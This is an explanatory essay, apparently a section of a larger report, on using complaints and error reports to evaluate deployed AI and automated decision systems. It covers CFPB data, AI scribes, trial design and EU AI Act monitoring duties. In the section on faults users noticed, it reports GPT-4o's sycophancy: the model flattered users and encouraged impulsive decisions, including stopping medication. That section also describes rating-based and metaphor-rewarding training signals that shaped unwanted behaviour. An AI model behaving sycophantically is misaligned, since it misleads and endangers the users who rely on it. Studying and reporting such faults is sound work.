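VAERS staff watch for unusually many reports of one side effect after one vaccine, and a pattern can lead to further research or a public warning. The CFPB's complaint system mainly gets companies to answer individual complaints. In 2025 the agency sent about 6 million complaints to companies, which answered more than 99 per cent on time. Companies closed 53 per cent with only an explanation and 37 per cent with non-monetary relief, such as a corrected credit report.

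Dai and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no enforcement or legislation triggered by insights from this database. They attributed this to the focus on individual complaints, since academic researchers have found troubling trends by analysing the complaints together.

If their statement means that complaints play no part in enforcement, it seems to conflict with the agency's own account. CFPB's *The Bureau’s enforcement work* lists consumer complaints among the sources that help the agency decide what to investigate. Littwin (2016), whom Dai and colleagues cite on how the database operates, wrote that the agency used complaints to inform enforcement, supervision and new rules. PerformLine, a compliance company, quotes Chris D'Angelo, formerly of the CFPB, as saying that complaints "factored heavily" in enforcement.

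However, none of these accounts describes a case that began with a statistical pattern in the database. Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Complaint Process Database* (2025) credits a complaint with starting the investigation of Wells Fargo's fake bank accounts, but that complaint came from a whistleblower, and the CFPB leaves whistleblower tips out of its complaint figures. Complaints seem to help the agency choose targets, but there is no clear example of the database exposing a fault the way VAERS can.

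The over-representation test would be hard to run on the CFPB's data. Only 10 per cent of complaints in 2025 gave the consumer's age, for example, and the analyst would also need to know the ages of each company's customers. RMAI (2026), a trade association for the debt-collection industry, points out that the agency says the complaints are not a statistical sample. Vaccine reports to VAERS aren't a statistical sample either, but analysts can compare them with the number of people vaccinated.

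Berry reports in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (2026) that the CFPB stopped publishing consumers' descriptions of their complaints out of concern that the information is one-sided. Reports are always one-sided, which is a good reason to check them before acting but a weaker reason to withhold them. ProPublica had drawn on the descriptions for several of its stories, according to Jacobs in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move* (ProPublica, 2026).

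### Mistaken, strategic and repeated reports

Mistaken reports can distort the results even if everyone is honest. Dai and colleagues give a second formula, for a group's actual rate of harm:

rate of harm ≥ (β − f) ÷ (t − f)

Here *t* is how often harmed members of the group report, and *f* is how often unharmed members do, each divided by the average reporting rate for everyone. In the paper's example, β is 1.5, *t* is 2 and *f* is 1, so the system harms at least half of the group. If *f* were 1.4, the minimum would fall to 17 per cent.

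Checking a random sample of reports from each group would help. Suppose reviewers confirm 40 per cent of the reports from people with common surnames and 80 per cent of the rest. Of every 100 reports, 35 came from the first group, so 14 of those and 52 of the others would be valid. The first group's share would fall from 35 per cent of all reports to 21 per cent of valid ones, almost the same as its share of applicants. Such a check can't correct for valid complaints that people never make.

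Repeated reports cause a different problem, because the test treats each report as separate evidence. If 20 of 100 reports come from one group, and each person in that group files three times instead of once, the group's share rises from 20 to 43 per cent. Companies returned about 302,200 complaints to the CFPB as duplicates in 2025, and another 469,800 because they suspected fraud by the consumer. One national credit bureau made over 90 per cent of the fraud returns. That bureau may have received more bad complaints, but it may also have used the label more freely than its competitors.

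The CFPB blames abuse for part of the surge in credit complaints, but it also reports that the three national bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Companies have used that category inconsistently, and deleting an entry doesn't prove it was wrong. Still, the figures don't support dismissing the whole increase as abuse.

### AI-written complaints and appeals

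The CFPB also lists language models and AI agents among the likely causes of the surge, but doesn't estimate how many complaints they wrote. National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that the credit bureaus and industry groups blame "AI bots" for some of the surge. They have an interest in blaming bots because they have to answer the complaints.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests the problem is wider. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, found 84 recent surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions that officials or other reputable sources attributed to AI. Officials made the link in 58 of them. Ten involved complaints to regulators and nine involved benefits, and the collection also includes objections to Dutch property valuations. Some German social courts largely attributed a 55 per cent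 rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. In almost every surge, people seem to have used a language model to write the text and filed it themselves. Schmitz and colleagues stress that their method can't show how much of any surge AI caused.

In Britain, Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, obtained figures showing more people contacting the main complaints services, but treats chatbots only as a possible cause.

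*The New Pro Se* (2026) examined the actual complaints that people without lawyers filed to start federal civil lawsuits in the United States. It estimated that a net 13.9 per cent of recent complaints not written on standard forms show signs of AI drafting. These complaints cited far more legal sources than the others, but courts dismissed them more often, and the people who filed them were no more likely to win. People with weak cases may be more inclined to use AI, so AI didn't necessarily make the cases worse.

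The suspected AI users were also disproportionately first-time filers. Some of them might never have complained without help, which is useful if they have found real errors. But if one group adopts these tools faster than another, *b* changes again. AI can also make repeated reports harder to spot, because a campaign can use a model to reword each of 500 copies of the same letter.

Attempts to filter out bad reports can also change who complains. In February 2026 the CFPB added three pages that people must click through before filing. Consumer advocates expect these to reduce submissions, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026). The agency has also introduced two-factor authentication, which requires people to verify an email address and a mobile number. In National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help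 or hurt*, the debt collector Dean Kaplan predicts that such steps will deter legitimate complaints without stopping many frivolous ones, while the lawyer Joann Needleman calls the volume of duplicates "overwhelming". Both could be right. People without a mobile phone may give up, while a credit repair firm can build the extra steps into its routine. Grouping complaints about the same incident after they arrive could instead remove many duplicates from the count without making it harder to complain.

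## Using disclosure to evaluate a deployed model

Complaints can also serve as a test of a deployed model, if someone can trace them to a cause. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of faults that their own tests missed and users later noticed. Because these users already knew they were dealing with an AI, their reports show what complaints can add to internal evaluation, but not what happens when people first learn from a notice that an AI is involved.

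### Faults that users noticed

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions. Within three days, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong, and it restored the old version.

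OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the sycophancy worse because people often prefer answers that agree with them. A rating records only whether someone liked an answer. According to Dai and colleagues' 2026 paper on pooled reports, users also complained online that the model encouraged people to stop taking their medication. A complaint like that describes what went wrong, so a reviewer can check it.

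In August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three bugs in the systems that run the models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one bug sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints did not point to any single cause. Still, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a running notice about the incident, says that detailed reports from users helped the company isolate the bugs.

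On 14 April 2026, Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* described public complaints about Claude's performance. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blamed three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool. One was meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it at every later step, so Claude lost track of why it had made its previous choices. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard for Anthropic to reproduce.

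Another change was an instruction to the model to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm, but when Anthropic investigated the complaints with a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3 per cent drop in performance. The remaining change is a weaker example of a missed fault, because Anthropic already knew its effect. The company had chosen to reduce how long the model thinks by default, although its tests had shown that this would make the model slightly less capable. Users told the company that it had made the wrong trade-off.

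| Fault | Time in use | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | about 5 days | apparently all users of the model |
| Claude Sonnet 4: worse answers | 30 days | a small share of requests, rising in the last week |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4: worse answers | 10 days | some requests |
| Claude Code: less thinking by default | 34 days | people who kept the default setting |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 15 days | sessions left idle for over an hour |
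| Claude Code: answers too short | 4 days | users generally |

The faults that affected nearly everyone lasted less than a week, while those that affected only some users or requests lasted longer. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic was already looking into complaints when it introduced the length limit. Patchy faults should still be harder to recognise. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March and at first struggled to distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

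Social media adds its own bias. Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that examples of the sycophancy spread quickly online because it was easy to demonstrate and often funny. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. Those stories reached national magazines, but OpenAI made no comparable public response at the time. The problem was harder to fix than a bad update, but Dai and colleagues suspect that the format of the stories also mattered, because each read as one family's misfortune.

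A company could look for such patterns itself instead of waiting for a post to go viral. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had only recently recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Dai and colleagues analysed a ChatGPT forum on Reddit and found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support had grown substantially after GPT-4o's release a year earlier. They say an analyst could have seen the change almost as it happened, though posts on one forum can't show how common such use was.

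A user's complaint can also lead investigators to a fault that the user did not describe. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users said that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company therefore checked the model for verbal tics, and that a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins in its answers asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent. Months later, OpenAI found that responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". It then traced the habit to a training signal that rewarded metaphors about creatures. The fault was mostly harmless, but the investigation shows that tracing a complaint to its cause can take a lot of internal data.

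Chatbot users can find faults much more easily than the nurse in Denver. They see hundreds of answers, can repeat a question, and can compare results with other users. Anthropic especially valued reports with specific examples that its staff could reproduce, which someone with one refusal letter can't supply.

Even chatbot users may not be told when the model changes. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Users who know the date and version of a change can say whether a problem began before or after it.

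### Patients whose notes an AI drafts

Some people affected by a generative model never use it. For example, an AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. The doctor knows an AI wrote the draft, but a patient who later reads the finished note may not.

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses feedback that doctors at a large US hospital system sent from within an AI scribe. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used it in 50,123 appointments and left written comments on 467 of them, or 0.93 per cent. After removing comments unrelated to safety, the researchers grouped the remaining 390 by topic. The largest group (18.5 per cent) concerned medication, including misspelled drug names and wrong doses. Other comments described statements attributed to the wrong speaker, or conditions the patient did not have.

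The comments show that these errors occur, but not how often. Only 55 of the 470 doctors wrote any, and one doctor wrote 151. A group of comments about sleep medicine seems to reflect one specialist who complained a lot, so it doesn't show that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine. Dai and colleagues also point out that a doctor may correct a mistake without reporting it. A hospital could find many of these unreported corrections by comparing the AI's drafts with the notes that doctors signed.

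That comparison would miss any mistake the doctor also overlooked, but the patient might catch it. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 survey, conducted before AI scribes were common, of patients at three US health systems that let people read their notes online. Of the 22,889 patients who had read at least one note in the past year, 21.1 per cent said they had found a mistake. Of those, 42.3 per cent (about 9 per cent of all readers) thought the mistake was serious.

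Patients were well placed to see many of the mistakes. A pianist saw a doctor about pain in one hand, but the note recorded no pain. Others read that they had denied symptoms nobody had asked them about. One patient found that a transplant centre had mixed their records with those of someone with the same name, as had happened to the nurse. Of 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes, 27.5 per cent concerned a diagnosis, 14 per cent medication or allergies, and 6.5 per cent a note about the wrong patient.

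The 21.1 per cent is the share of respondents who said they had ever found a mistake in their notes, not the share of notes that contained one, and some respondents had been reading their notes for years. Among those who had read one note in the past year, 9.9 per cent reported a mistake, compared with 27 per cent of those who had read four or more. Nobody checked the reports against the records, and only 21.7 per cent of the invited patients replied. Smaller surveys found lower figures. In *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 17.8 per cent of 445 patients had noticed an error, and in *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 12.4 per cent of 210 had.

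The people who noticed mistakes were also unrepresentative. A quarter of readers with a master's degree or doctorate reported one, compared with 12 per cent of those with a high school education or less. Health care workers and people in poor health reported mistakes more often than others. Some of this may reflect real differences in the notes, since sicker patients have longer records. But a hospital that relied on patients' reports would probably learn less about errors in the notes of less educated patients.

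Bell and colleagues did not study whether telling patients that an AI was involved would make them read their notes more carefully. A hospital could test this by adding "AI drafted this note" to a random half of its notes and giving every patient the same button for reporting mistakes. If the hospital briefly kept recordings of visits, with patients' permission, reviewers could check reported mistakes against what the doctor and patient said. This would settle many disputes far more reliably than reviewing a refused loan, where no one knows whether the applicant would have repaid.

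### A trial of four notices

The same approach would work for refusals. Suppose a company sends each person it refuses one of four notices, chosen at random. The first gives only the decision. The second adds that an AI contributed, the third adds the main reasons and the data behind them, and the fourth adds a simple way to contest the decision, such as a link to a form with the person's details already filled in.

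The main result would be the number of confirmed errors per 1,000 notices sent. The rate should be per notice rather than per challenge because the wording can change who contests a decision, which also affected the published figures from RAND's experiment. Reviewers should not know which version of the notice each person received, and should record why they changed a decision. Without those reasons, the company could mistake an error caused by a missing document for a fault in the model.

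Confirmed errors are rare, so the trial has to be large. To compare two notices, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of confirmed errors. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 2 to 4 errors per 1,000 notices, n is about 11,700, or 46,800 people across four groups. If the company wants to make three comparisons without increasing its overall risk of a false positive, it needs about 15,700 people per group.

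Smaller effects take far more people to detect. A rise from 2 to 3 per 1,000 would take about 39,100 people per group. In the earlier example of 20,000 refusals, a notice that made more readers suspicious raised the number of confirmed errors from 25 to 34. Detecting that increase would take well over 100,000 people per group, so only a very large lender, insurer or public agency could measure it.

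The table shows invented results for a trial with 11,700 people in each group.

| Notice | Challenges | Confirmed errors | Confirmed errors per 1,000 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 117 | 23 | 2.0 |
| AI named | 293 | 29 | 2.5 |
| Reasons and data added | 188 | 47 | 4.0 |
| Simple way to contest added | 420 | 70 | 6.0 |

In this example, naming the AI produces 176 more challenges but only six more confirmed errors, and those six could easily be due to chance. Even if the effect were real, reviewers would open 29 extra files for each extra error. If 5 per cent of all refusals are wrong, a random audit of refusals would find one error in every 20 files. The company would then do better to spend the extra review time on a random audit, unless the complaints revealed defects that an audit would miss. Adding a simple way to contest a refusal would be worthwhile, because it requires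 only about ten extra reviews per extra error.

Counting new defects is harder than counting errors, because a trial of this size might reveal only a few and people in different groups may report the same one. Investigators could ask which defects they would have recognised from each group's cases alone, rather than crediting each defect to the group that reported it first. The company should repair a serious defect as soon as it finds one, even though this reduces the number of later errors in every group. It can record the date of the repair and analyse the periods before and after it separately.

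Each notice adds to the one before, so the trial can't show whether reasons would work just as well without mentioning AI. Testing this would require a fifth notice with reasons and data but no mention of AI. That notice would be useful because most of the evidence from credit refusals comes from letters of that kind.

The law also limits what a company can test. A US lender can't send a notice that leaves out both the reasons and the right to request them, and from January 2027 many companies in Colorado will have to disclose the software's role. Those companies could still vary how prominently they mention the AI, how much data they show and how easy the decision is to contest. Nobody in the trial should lose a right of appeal they would otherwise have.

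### Auditing the silent cases and keeping the tests

The trial counts only errors that somebody contested. To estimate the rest, auditors could fully review a random 1,000 of the uncontested refusals. If 50 of them were wrong, the company would estimate that about 2,300 uncontested refusals in the trial were wrong, compared with 169 errors confirmed through reports. The notices together would have led to the discovery of about 7 per cent of the errors, ranging from about 4 per cent for the shortest notice to about 11 per cent for the fullest.

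The auditors should also record the cause of each error. If 30 of the 50 errors came from the same unreported defect, the company would know that people can't see that defect even with the fullest notice, so better letters would be unlikely to expose it.

Once investigators confirm a defect, the company can add a permanent test for it. For the nurse's matching rule, the test would use invented files for two women with the same surname, first initial and year of birth, but different full names. Every new version of the software would have to keep the two files separate before it could be released. Engineers should vary the names and dates. Otherwise, someone could fix the software for those two women and leave the rule faulty for everyone else.

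OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions. A test has to produce a clear pass or fail. InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticized the test Anthropic published for one of its 2025 bugs because it only printed the model's outputs and left a person to judge them.

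A company can also use a confirmed defect to test its review process. After finding the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. Given the code needed for context, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. One bug is weak evidence about either model, but a company with 50 such defects could measure what share of them each new review method catches.

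### Estimating how many defects remain

If a company keeps separate lists of the defects found by internal evaluation and by reports, it can estimate how many neither has found. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They might catch and mark 20, return them, and later catch 15. If five of the 15 have marks, about a third of the fish in the lake are probably marked, so there are about 60.

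For defects, the calculation is

estimated total = found internally × found by reports ÷ found by both

If a company finds 20 defects through internal evaluation and 15 through reports, with five on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60. The company knows of 30 different defects, so about 30 remain undiscovered. The estimate is very rough because the overlap is so small. It would be 75 with four shared defects and 50 with six.

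The formula also assumes that a defect on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the other. That is doubtful here, because audits are better at finding common, hidden defects and reports are better at finding rare, obvious ones. Suppose a system really has 40 defects, 20 of each kind:

| | Hidden defects | Obvious defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 20 | 20 | 40 |
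| Found internally | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Found by reports | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Expected on both lists | 2.4 | 2.4 | about 5 |

The company would see the same 20, 15 and 5 as before and estimate 60 defects when there were only 40. The overlap is small because the two methods find different kinds of defects, not because many defects remain.

The opposite error, an estimate that is too low, is more dangerous. It happens when both methods tend to find the same easy defects, which makes the overlap large. The method also can't count defects that neither staff nor affected people could detect, so there could be another 40 of these without changing any of the numbers. A low estimate is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe, though a high one is still a good reason to keep looking for defects.

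The lists also have to stay independent. If staff read the complaints before choosing what to test, the same defects will appear on both lists and the estimate will fall. A separate team can avoid this by finishing the internal evaluation before seeing the complaints.

### Who should receive the reports

A report is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The landlord can reverse the decision to reject the nurse, but only the screening company can change the matching rule. Both may be reluctant to tell a regulator. If several companies bought the same software component, each may receive one complaint and dismiss it as an isolated mistake.

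In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) propose a shared system for reporting flaws. They write that many independent researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer even though competing models often have similar flaws. They recommend a standard form that records the system, the time, how to reproduce the flaw, and how often it occurs. A central body would send the form to every affected company and, after a delay for repairs, to the public. Developers would also promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules. Without such a system, Longpre says in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people either email the developer privately or shame it on social media, and neither ensures a repair.

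*FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a working open-source tool for reporting AI flaws, whose designers examined 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, anyone can fill in one form and send it to developers, government agencies, incident databases and other bodies. But only a few organisations had agreed to receive the reports when *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the tool's release in July.

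Such tools suit a researcher who can repeat a test much better than they suit someone with one refusal letter. The nurse can't say how often the fault occurs and may not know the name of the software. Her notice could supply some of this information if it included a reference number for the software version and a link to the reporting form.

Routing reports also isn't enough to find patterns in them. Dai and colleagues (2026) distinguish flaw disclosure, which usually handles one report at a time, from systems that combine many reports to evaluate a model, such as their test for groups that send more than their share of reports. They compare who might run such a system. A developer has the most data and can fix the model, but may ignore or hide the results. A customer such as a hospital can change how its staff use the product and press the developer for a fix. An outside body can publish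 its findings, but has little information beyond the reports and often lacks lasting funding. Dai and colleagues note that UberCheats, a once-praised browser extension that people used to examine Uber's system, no longer exists.

It would be sensible to send each complaint about a refusal to the organisation that made the decision, and a copy without personal details to an outside body. The organisation could correct the decision quickly, and the outside body could check whether the same software was causing complaints elsewhere.

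### Monitoring duties in the EU

The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to do some of this work. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, including data from the organisations that use it. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them, and within 10 days if someone may have died as a result. Serious incidents include serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

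Like Article 86, these two articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026. They will probably have little effect on most hiring, credit and benefits systems until 2 December 2027, when the rules that classify those systems as high-risk start to apply. Article 26(5), which requires organisations that use these systems to monitor them and warn the developer, also applies from that date.

The largest general-purpose models have separate rules. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A month of slightly worse answers, like Claude's in 2025, would probably not count as a serious incident.

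Most single refusals would not count as serious incidents. One false eviction might, if it led to unlawful discrimination, but an ordinary mistake about one applicant probably would not, even if the same defect had affected 500 people. Article 72 could cover such a defect, because developers may use data from many sources, but it does not specifically require them to invite complaints from affected people or to audit the cases of people who don't complain. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the Act, but an affected person would first have to suspect one, which depends on the information in the notice.

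### What the reports cost

In the invented trial, reviewers would handle 1,018 challenges. At two hours each, that is about a year's work for one full-time employee, not counting time spent investigating defects or auditing cases that nobody challenged. A company could reduce the work by first checking the challenges that name a specific false fact, but it should still review a random sample of the vague ones, because people harmed by a hidden defect may have nothing specific to report.

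Of those challenges, 849 would not lead to a correction, and some of the people who made them would have spent weeks hoping for a different answer. Naming the AI without giving reasons would add the most disappointment for each extra correction. In medicine, a label could also worry patients whose notes are accurate and make some less open with a doctor who records them. A trial should therefore measure trust and distress as well as errors.

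The least visible burden falls on the people who find the mistakes. Some of the patients in Bell and colleagues' survey got a quick correction, but others spent months trying, were ridiculed or never heard back. One wrote that they had repeatedly tried to fix an error that was "STILL wrong". If each challenge in the trial took an affected person three hours, affected people would do more than 3,000 hours of unpaid work in total, exceeding the reviewers' paid hours.

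A company might then find it cheaper to test less before release and let complaints reveal the faults. The harm would fall on people who had already lost an apartment or received the wrong treatment. Compensation could make this fairer. Anthropic reset the usage limits of all Claude Code subscribers after its 2026 faults, and software companies pay outsiders who report bugs. A screening company could likewise pay people whose complaints expose a defect. It would have to pay only for confirmed defects, or it might attract the kind of mass filing that the CFPB blames on credit repair firms.
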